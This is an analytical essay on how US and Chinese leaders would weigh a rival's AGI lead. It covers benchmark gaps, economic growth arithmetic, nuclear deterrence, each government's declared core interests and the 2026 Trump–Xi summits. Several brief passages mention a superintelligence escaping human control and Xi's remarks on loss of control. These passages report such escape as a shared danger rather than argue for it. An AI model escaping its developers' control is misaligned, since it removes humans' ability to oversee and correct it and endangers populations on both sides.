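# What Chinese and American Leaders Each Stand to Lose from a Rival's AGI

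## AGI, the two rivals, and what counts as an existential loss

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many people now expect it within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. The United States and China lead AI development. They are also each other's main rivals, and both have nuclear weapons. Much of the writing on AI and security therefore focuses on the possibility that one of them will develop AGI before the other.

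People often describe this as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and his co-authors see little sign that China's government is trying to win such a race. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, differs slightly. It says that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but isn't the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. This disagreement matters less for the question of losses, because a government that never tried to be first can still lose a lot by coming second.

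How much either country would lose from its rival's AGI affects how far it might go to stop that rival, whether by sabotage, ultimatum or, in the worst case, attack.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the median human on most cognitive tasks. Rendall and his co-authors set it at the most competent humans. A threshold of "capable humans" falls somewhere between the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), instead requires that a system be able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

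The wording of a question about AGI can change the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labor until 2116. Many forecasts have moved earlier since then. Still, a leader who worries about a machine that can do the work is worrying about a different event from one who worries about an economy that no longer needs workers.

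Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. Human-level AGI would be more like a single worker that its owner could copy as often as the supply of chips allowed. Neither would be all-powerful, because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence. An analyst who forgets these limits will overestimate what a rival's superintelligence could take away.

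A recent change in American official language has made the word harder to use. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. For now, the order changes little beyond the wording federal agencies use. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term currently means the same as "artificial intelligence" does in existing federal law. An American official who talks about super intelligence may therefore mean ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

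A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to secure one's preferred outcomes against any rival and to keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a point at which the leading actor can hold its advantage indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global one. A lead that disappeared after six months would not qualify.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that superintelligence might give one nation such an advantage, and they compare that nation to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. CNAS is more reserved, saying that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that if a well-funded spy service can steal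 a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), a capable competitor can keep catching up. Nobody can settle in advance whether AGI would bring such an advantage, so an analyst has to specify the size of the lead before asking what the other side would lose.

### Who decides

A small Communist Party leadership headed by Xi Jinping makes the decisions in China. Xi is the Party's general secretary, the state president, and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. The constitution has not limited the number of presidential terms since 2018. The Party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, had seven members when Xi began his third term as general secretary in 2022. Outsiders learn very little about its members' debates and have to infer what they value from speeches, documents and conduct. Companies, some of them private, build most of China's leading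 AI models, but no independent court or legislature can check the Party's power over them.

More people take part in the American decision. The president commands the armed forces and directs the intelligence agencies. Congress writes the laws and controls the money. The technology comes from private laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which answer to investors and customers as well as to the law.

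In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Days earlier, the leaders of six technology companies had signed an accord with the president on controls and audits for their most advanced models. The commitments are voluntary, as Arnold & Porter explain. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

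American leaders disagree about selling AI chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues write that by November 2026 lawmakers were circulating a revised bill that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and that a push for stricter controls had support in both parties. A member of Congress who wants that ban and a president who approved the sales evidently don't put the same value on denying AI to China, so it would be a mistake to treat America as having a single stake.

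Whatever Congress and the laboratories think, an order to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project would in practice come from the US president, or in China from Xi and the few people around him. The losses these leaders think they would suffer therefore matter most to threats of such an attack.

### Stakes, and the four things that can be lost

A stake is what a leader would lose if the rival succeeded, weighted by how much the leader values it. If a rival's AGI led an American ally to change sides, one president might treat this as a disaster and another as a saving, so their stakes would differ even though the loss was the same. The probability that the rival succeeds is a separate estimate, because a leader can have a great deal at stake in an unlikely outcome.

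At the far end of the scale lies the existential loss, after which the loser no longer exists to recover from it. In a contest between countries, the loser could be:

1. the leader, who may lose office or life;
2. the regime, meaning the people and institutions that rule, such as the Communist Party in China or constitutional government in the United States;
3. the state, which may lose its independence to a foreign power;
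4. the nation, meaning the people themselves and their physical survival.

These losses often occur separately. Zhao Ziyang was general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party when protesters filled Tiananmen Square in 1989. He opposed martial law, lost his post and spent the rest of his life, more than fifteen years, under house arrest. His political career was over, but the Party kept power and China entered a long period of very fast growth.

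Lyndon Johnson's case is milder. The Vietnam War was going badly, and it led him to announce in March 1968 that he would not seek another term. The American side lost the war, but the United States kept its constitution, its independence and most of its alliances. South Vietnam ceased to exist as a state, but neither nation was physically destroyed, and most South Vietnamese lived on under the government in Hanoi.

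The Falklands War is a clear example of an existential loss for a regime but not for its country. Argentina's military rulers invaded the islands in April 1982, lost them to Britain in June, and gave way to an elected government at the end of 1983, but Argentina remained as independent as before.

No great power in modern times has suffered the physical destruction of its people, but a large nuclear war could cause it. Rendall and his co-authors add a second possible cause, a superintelligence that escapes human control. That danger would threaten both Americans and Chinese whichever country built the system, so counting it as a loss to a rival confuses the comparison.

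The two political systems also tie a leader's fate to the regime's in different ways. Americans replace presidents routinely, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so he is due to leave office in January 2029 whatever Chinese laboratories achieve. Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, and Zhao's case shows that a Chinese leader who falls may also lose his freedom. The Party has good reason to encourage the belief that Xi's survival, its own and China's are the same, but that belief needs testing.

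### Why stakes matter to threats

Other things being equal, the side with more to lose from a rival's AI project makes more credible threats to stop it. If one government warns the other to halt a project or see it sabotaged, carrying out the warning would risk war with a nuclear power. A government that expected to lose little from the project would be unlikely to take that risk, so the target could ignore the warning. If the government expected to lose a great deal, it might well go ahead, and a target that understood this would have reason to believe the warning.

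Rendall and his co-authors think that this could apply to AI. They write that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, rather than accept a rival's decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at runaway speed.

They also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's AGI project, and it is hard to picture either government starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The first doubt concerns the stake itself, since even an enormous loss adds nothing to a leader's threats if he has never taken it seriously.

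Leaders can also overestimate the threat from a rival's new weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Less than three weeks later, President Johnson won that year's election by a landslide, and the American state has survived alongside a nuclear-armed China ever since.

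### The order of the assessment

An analyst who wants to compare the two sides can proceed in this order.

1. Specify the lead. What can the rival's AI do, how far behind is the other country, and how long will the gap last?
2. Read the declared interests. Each government has published what it says it cannot give up.
3. Test them. Governments exaggerate, and their conduct can give them away. An administration that licenses advanced chips for sale to China is not behaving as if Chinese AI threatened the nation's life. Rendall and his co-authors draw a similar inference when they write that American policy has not been consistently that of a country in a race.
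4. Sort the losses. For each one, ask whether the leader, the regime, the state or the nation would cease to exist. If none of them would, the loss may still be very serious, but it is not existential.
5. Estimate credibility. How high a risk of war would each leader accept to avoid the loss, and does the other side know it?
6. Check the estimate against expert forecasts and crisis exercises. They offer some test of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that great powers will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

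It is better to assess what each side's leaders stand to lose before judging whether they would attack, because someone who has already decided that China would attack an American data center, or that it never would, can always find a stake that justifies that view.

A common mistake in this field is to call a loss existential without saying for whom. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, write that a state which builds and controls a highly capable AI poses "a direct threat to the survival of its peers". The peers are states, but it is unclear what about them would fail to survive. If the AI could disarm a rival's nuclear forces, the rival's independence would be in danger. If it only made the rival's economy look sluggish, a president's party might lose the next election, or the Communist Party might lose its reputation for competence.

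The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", quoted in the same paper, makes sense only to someone who distinguishes between these losses. It implies that the death of the nation would be less bad than the loss of its political system. Many people would disagree, including some of those who would die.

Leaders have a motive to blur the difference between the nation's survival and their own hold on power, since national survival sounds like a better cause. An analyst who goes along with this will overrate some threats, because the public and the generals may not accept a nuclear risk to save one leader's career. He may also underrate others, because a ruler could lose his freedom or his life over something the nation would barely notice, and may be quite willing to gamble to prevent that.

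## Specify the lead: what a rival's AGI could take away

If China built AGI first, an American president's losses would depend on how long China's lead lasted and what its system could do. If American laboratories matched it six months later, the damage might be limited to a quarter of poor earnings at a few technology companies and some difficult questions in Congress. If they were still behind ten years later, China might have the larger economy and the better-equipped army. If the Chinese system could also find every American missile submarine, the president might have to take orders from Beijing. The assessment starts by specifying the lead because "China gets AGI first" describes all of these situations.

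Three cases cover most of the range.

1. A short lead, which the other side closes within a year or two, before the leader has rebuilt much of its economy or armed forces around AGI.
2. A long lead, which lasts about a decade and shows up in economic growth and conventional weapons, while both sides can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
3. A decisive strategic advantage, which the other side can never undo.

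Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a country leading in AGI would have a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only if it could reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it found acceptable. They think it far from clear that anyone could do this.

### How far behind China is now

President Trump says that America is ahead, and by most measures it is. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every frontier model on that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

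In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. So even a lag of a few months can mean a noticeable difference in ability. The open-model lag is only a rough proxy for China's, though people often use it as one. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but OpenAI and Google have released open models too, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

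Hacking ability is closer to what a general or a spy chief would care about. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the stronger of the two, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

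The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions beyond cyber. It also does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The autumn results were a little worse for China, although they come from different tests. In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open models in cyber and was 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but finished far behind the American leaders. The American partner in that test, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attaches a wide margin of error to Kimi K3's cyber score because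 it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The developers could not have seen two of the nine. CAISI also thinks the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that the gap has stayed roughly constant on an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

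Other analysts see almost no gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% after a September release from DeepSeek, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for one of Anthropic's.

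These percentages compare test scores and don't measure a lead in time. If all the leading models already do well on a test, a gap of two or three points may reflect a large difference in ability. Public tests may also overstate the ability of the models that are behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can train for tests they have seen.

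By late November the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimated gap of up to nine months. Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American laboratories had become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. On the Artificial Analysis index the top American model scored 65 and the top Chinese one 47, though the firm had recently changed its method. Such rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

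Four to nine months is a reasonable summary of the lead. Most of the measurements compare released models, so they leave out whatever the laboratories are using internally. They also leave out how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run, and how quickly its companies and armed forces put models to use. They don't measure how close anyone is to AGI, for which there is no agreed test.

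If one country reached AGI tomorrow, the other would probably be less than a year behind. But Patell and Guest mention that a small lead might compound, because better AI helps its owner build better AI. If progress became ten times faster and the follower stayed seven months behind, those seven months would contain as much progress as nearly six years do now.

Copying could narrow a rival's lead. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

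### What a long lead would do to the two economies

The growth case needs only one formula. If the leader's economy grows at a rate g1 and the follower's at g2, then

ratio after T years = starting ratio × ((1 + g1) / (1 + g2))^T

Suppose America has AGI and its economy grows by 10% a year, while China's grows by 4.5%, a little below the official figure for 2025. The ratio of American to Chinese output then rises by a factor of 1.10/1.045, or about 1.053, each year and 1.67 over ten years. If America grows by 30% a year instead, the ten-year factor is 8.9. If China has AGI and grows by 10% a year while America grows by 2%, the ratio moves in China's favor by a factor of 2.13 over ten years.

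In 2025 the American economy produced about $31 trillion and the Chinese economy about $19.5 trillion at market exchange rates. Starting from there and leaving out inflation and currency movements, ten years of growth would give these results, in trillions of 2025 dollars:

| Assumed growth per year | United States | China | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2025 | 31 | 19.5 | 63% |
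| Nobody has AGI: US 2%, China 4.5% | 38 | 30 | 80% |
| US has AGI: US 10%, China 4.5% | 80 | 30 | 38% |
| US has AGI: US 30%, China 4.5% | 427 | 30 | 7% |
| China has AGI: US 2%, China 10% | 38 | 51 | 134% |

In every row the country without AGI ends up richer than it began. China's economy grows by more than half even when America's grows to 14 times its size. But the country without AGI loses relative position, and how much that matters to its leaders depends on whether they care more about their people's incomes or their country's rank.

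The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. A Chinese leader who expected to reach 80% of American output and got 38% would feel a bigger loss than one who compared 38% with today's 63%. An American president would see China overtake the United States after a little over six years.

These figures also depend on how one compares the two economies. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy is already about a third larger than America's. Market exchange rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, while the adjusted figures are more useful for spending at home, such as soldiers' pay and shells from domestic factories.

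The growth rates are guesses. China grew by around 10% a year for three decades, but it was catching up with richer countries. No country at the technological frontier has done the same, and no large economy has grown by 30% a year for a decade. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues think growth could speed up comparably, provided AI overcame the limits on physical resources.

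James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gives a reason to expect less of AGI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. AGI might produce a brilliant idea for a new weapon, but people would still have to build the factories and make thousands of small decisions, and more intelligence doesn't remove their disagreements over many of those decisions.

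A less obvious assumption is that the follower gains nothing from AGI for ten years. If it lagged by seven months, it would soon be growing quickly too. A seven-month head start at 10% growth against 4.5% changes the ratio of the two economies by only about 3%, and even 30% against 4.5% changes it by about 14%. But the follower might grow more slowly than 4.5% or 2% if the leader's companies took over its export markets. The length of the lead probably deserves the most attention of all the inputs, because even very fast growth takes years to change the balance between two economies of this size.

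A richer country can also buy more weapons, and AGI might make the weapons better. Fearon expects it to help mainly with targeting and with breaking into the enemy's military networks. If China had these improvements first, it might be able to disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favor defenders once several countries had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors would find them.

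In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that if America came second to China in the race to AGI and nuclear deterrence held, America could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. China could win wars by proxy, or expand in the South China Sea, without much fear that an American president would start a nuclear war in response.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

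The main difference between a long lead and a decisive strategic advantage is whether the weaker side still has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Fearon thinks the weaker side would keep one. He points to North Korea. America has far more wealth and warheads, but it hasn't been able to stop the North Korean nuclear program, and North Korea's weapons make an invasion too dangerous. By the same reasoning, China couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed America just by growing at 10% a year.

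To escape retaliation, a country with AGI would need either a strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a plan had 1,000 necessary, independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, it would work only 37% of the time. The defender could lower the odds further with decoys.

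A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might avoid some of this, but Fearon thinks its effects would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender can also keep its nuclear systems off outside networks.

He is even more skeptical of a perfect defense. Missiles can change course unpredictably. An enemy could also deliver a bomb without a missile, by smuggling it in as traffickers do with drugs or sending it into a harbor on an underwater drone. A footnote repeats a suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, America could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and China could keep them in Lake Qinghai.

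Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who are less confident and worry that AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile launchers. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, imagines a superintelligence that finds an enemy's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disables them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether he is right. The weapons are old-fashioned and not networked, and seawater limits how far a submarine's noise travels before it becomes unusable. Still, a government that feared such an attack might give more people launch authority or set its missiles to fire automatically, either of which would make an accidental war more likely.

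Fearon gives good reasons to think that no leader could be sure a disarming strike would work, but this doesn't show that it couldn't work. Many of his countermeasures would also take time to build, and he accepts that how quickly they could be built would depend on politics and organization. A country that discovered its rival's breakthrough late, in the middle of an intelligence explosion, might not have enough time.

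China would have more reason to worry about this than America. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and deploys roughly 1,700 of them. China has a little over 600, and outside analysts think it stores most of them apart from their missiles in peacetime. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 95% of either stockpile. About 185 American warheads would survive, or about 30 Chinese ones. If missile defenses then stopped nine out of ten, roughly 18 American warheads would get through, compared with three Chinese. Real losses would be less uniform, since one undetected American submarine can carry around 90 warheads. But the example shows why the same improvement in sensors or defenses would bring China much closer to having no warheads left to retaliate with.

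Three warheads could still destroy three American cities, and a sane president would probably not accept that for any gain. The danger is that Chinese leaders may not want to count on the president being sane.

### What each side believes about the lead

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in another chapter of the same collection that deterrence depends less on AGI's arrival and real effects than on what leaders believe about them. He lists four things that enthusiasts expect from AGI: irresistible offensive power, invulnerable defenses, explosive growth, and tools of persuasion strong enough to reprogram an enemy's politics. A government that believed in any of these might fear a rival's AGI even if Fearon turned out to be right about all of them. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

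Beliefs could also make a government calmer than the facts would warrant. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to steal the research and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. But Patell and Guest cite a study which found that when China's military researchers considered AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, they treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

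The published measurements don't show what leaders believe. An official in Beijing who wants reassurance can cite the 3% gap, while a colleague who wants a bigger budget can cite the eight-month gap. An analyst therefore needs to estimate separately, for each capital, how large its leaders think the lead is and how large they fear it could become.

The table below lists what the trailing side could lose, assuming Fearon is right about a long lead. If the leading side has a decisive strategic advantage, the losses depend on what it wants. Goldstein and Salib imagine it demanding tribute or annexing territory, though it might also leave its rival alone.

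| What the side behind could lose | Short lead | Long lead | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Some sales, and a few percent of relative economic size | Much of its relative position, though incomes may keep rising | As much as the leader chose to take |
| Military position | Temporary security, mainly against cyberattack | Conventional parity or superiority, and the ability to win distant wars | Any effective defense |
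| Nuclear deterrent | Nothing | Some safety, if fear leads to riskier launch arrangements | The ability to retaliate on a scale that would stop the leader |
| Political independence | Nothing | Some freedom to resist pressure on lesser matters | All of it, if the leader wished |

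## Read what each government has said it cannot lose

Both governments have published long lists of things they refuse to give up, but neither has published an account of what it would lose if the other got AGI first. An analyst can instead ask which items on those lists a rival's AGI would threaten. The lists need careful reading, because officials choose their words for an audience and the order of the items is only sometimes meaningful.

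### China's core interests

China's core interests are those its government declares it will not bargain away. The best-known early list comes from Dai Bingguo, a senior foreign policy official who visited Washington in July 2009 for talks with the Obama administration. At a joint press conference there, he asked the United States to respect China's core interests, according to Xinhua's *Respect of core interests key to China-US ties* (2009). According to China Digital Times, a website that translates Chinese media, he ranked China's basic system and state security first, sovereignty and territorial integrity second, and the stable development of the economy and society third.

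So Dai put the regime ahead of the territory. If an American AGI made China's economy look backward, it would directly damage his third interest. It would damage the first only if slower growth weakened the Party. Surveys and economic history are better evidence of whether that would happen than any official list.

The government's 2011 white paper, *China's Peaceful Development*, gives a longer list: state sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, the constitutional political system and social stability, and the basic safeguards for sustainable development. The political system is fifth here, after coming first in Dai's list. The new order doesn't show that the Party had come to care less about its own survival, because the white paper, unlike Dai, doesn't number the interests. The government also wrote it to reassure foreigners about China's rise, and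 sovereignty is a better opening for that audience than one-party rule.

China's first white paper on national security followed in May 2025. It calls the people's security the purpose of national security work and political security its fundamental task. Political security is the official term for the safety of Communist Party leadership and the socialist system. An official who follows the white paper would protect the Party first, even though the wording ranks the people above it, because the Party has always maintained that only its rule can keep the people safe.

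### The four red lines

Xi gave President Joe Biden a shorter list at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), lists four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's "path and system", and China's right to development.

"Path and system" means socialism under the Party's leadership. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China’s “Four Red Lines” and Its Warning to Trump* interprets this line as a warning not to seek regime change or try to split the Chinese people from the Party. It interprets the right to development as mainly about American tariffs and export controls, especially those on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

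Xi also told Biden that neither country should take away the other's right to development "so as to maintain its leading status". This covers American efforts to hold China back, but it doesn't obviously cover an American laboratory that reaches AGI first through its own work. OpenAI would cross none of the four red lines by announcing AGI, though Washington would cross one if it then used the system to turn Chinese citizens against the Party.

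The Council thinks Xi's real audience was Trump, who had just won the election. But Xi had already given Biden the same list in Bali in 2022, according to a later statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. "Path and system" comes second in that statement and third in the Lima account, so the order of the items below Taiwan probably doesn't mean much.

The Biden administration crossed the fourth line within weeks, when it tightened its chip controls again in early December 2024. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban hurt some American manufacturers but was far from a military threat. The Council had expected Washington to ignore all four lines and thought that Chinese leaders expected this too. The Council suggests that these leaders set the lines to warn of a sharp response and to have a written record to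 cite when they blamed the Americans for it.

### What American strategists have written

Each American administration writes its own strategy, so the country has no standing list of core interests. Three documents from Trump's second term matter most here.

In the National Security Strategy of December 2025, the administration's first aim is the survival and safety of the United States as an independent, sovereign republic. It then lists many other aims, including having the world's strongest economy and most advanced military. One of its "core, vital" interests is for American technology and standards to lead the world, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, but the strategy doesn't say that the republic would fall if Chinese standards led instead.

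America's current leaders criticize their predecessors for seeking permanent domination of the world and reject that goal, but they also want to prevent any other country from achieving it. They want to keep America's allies but have them pay much more.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, goes further on technology. It says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and it opens with a statement from Trump that calls unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative. But *Winning the Race* predicts that the winner will be the country with the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, models and applications that the rest of the world uses. A country could lose that race and still be rich, well armed and independent.

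The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 is calmer. It makes defending the homeland the Pentagon's first priority and deterring China its second. It says the United States doesn't want to dominate or humiliate China, only to stop China from dominating it or its allies, and that this requires neither regime change in Beijing nor any other existential struggle.

| Text | First item or aim | Place of the economy or technology |
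|---|---|---|
| Dai Bingguo, 2009 | Basic system and state security | Stable development, ranked third |
| Chinese white paper, 2011 | State sovereignty | Safeguards for development, listed last |
| Xi to Biden, 2024 | Taiwan | Right to development, listed last |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | The people's security as purpose, political security as fundamental task | Economic security as a foundation |
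| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Global dominance in AI | The whole subject |
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | Survival as an independent republic | Leadership in AI, among the vital interests |
| National Defense Strategy, 2026 | Defense of the homeland | A stronger arms industry, the last of four priorities |

Chinese officials openly list their system of rule among the things foreigners might threaten. The American authors mostly write as if the republic were safe and the contest were about its position in the world. This may reflect a real difference in stakes, or American officials may just find it harder to imagine losing their system of government.

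### Xi on AI

These documents are mostly about subjects other than AI. The two leaders' statements about AI are more direct evidence, though they too are usually made for an audience.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's leading group of about two dozen officials, held a study session on AI. Xi told its members to seize the opportunity and win the advantage, and he called for Chinese chips and software that foreigners couldn't cut off. In January 2026 he described AI as epoch-making.

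Xi Jinping's fullest public statement came on July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", as quoted in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026). He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above everyone else's. Just before the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

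Xi could have given this speech because he feared an American monopoly or because he wanted customers, and he may well have had both motives. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points out that the popularity of open Chinese models gives Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

He also raised the possibility of losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writes in the same collection that this was his first known mention of loss of control as an AI-specific risk. She warns that "controllability" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese official who asks for controllable AI may be worried about a system that its developers can't control, or about one that gives citizens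 censored information, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square. Only the second worry is plainly about political security, and an American system far short of AGI could cause it.

### Trump on AI

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump telling reporters on September 26, 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and added that some people put it at two. Public measurements suggest a lead closer to four to nine months. He may know about unreleased American models, or he may be boasting. If he believes the lead is two years, he has less reason to worry about a Chinese AGI.

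Two months later he sounded more worried. At a press conference on November 20, he said "super intelligence", or SI, "may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Global Times is Chinese state media, but it credits the quotation to CBS News.

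Taken literally, "whoever wins SI wins" would be the highest possible stake, but that is hard to reconcile with the administration's approval of chip sales to China. As of May 2026, it had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to NPR's *The latest from Trump's press conference* (2026), which cites a list released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

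Trump's answer, reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), is that China will make its own chips if America won't sell them. He added that he wanted to sell only older chips and would accept selling none. This position is reasonable for someone weighing sales against a modest security risk.

### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the May visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's red telephone. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what sort of incident would justify using it.

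Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

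The Chinese and American accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't match well. In the official Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and always keep AI under human control. The only joint decision in that version is to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump announced his guardrails the next day but gave no details.

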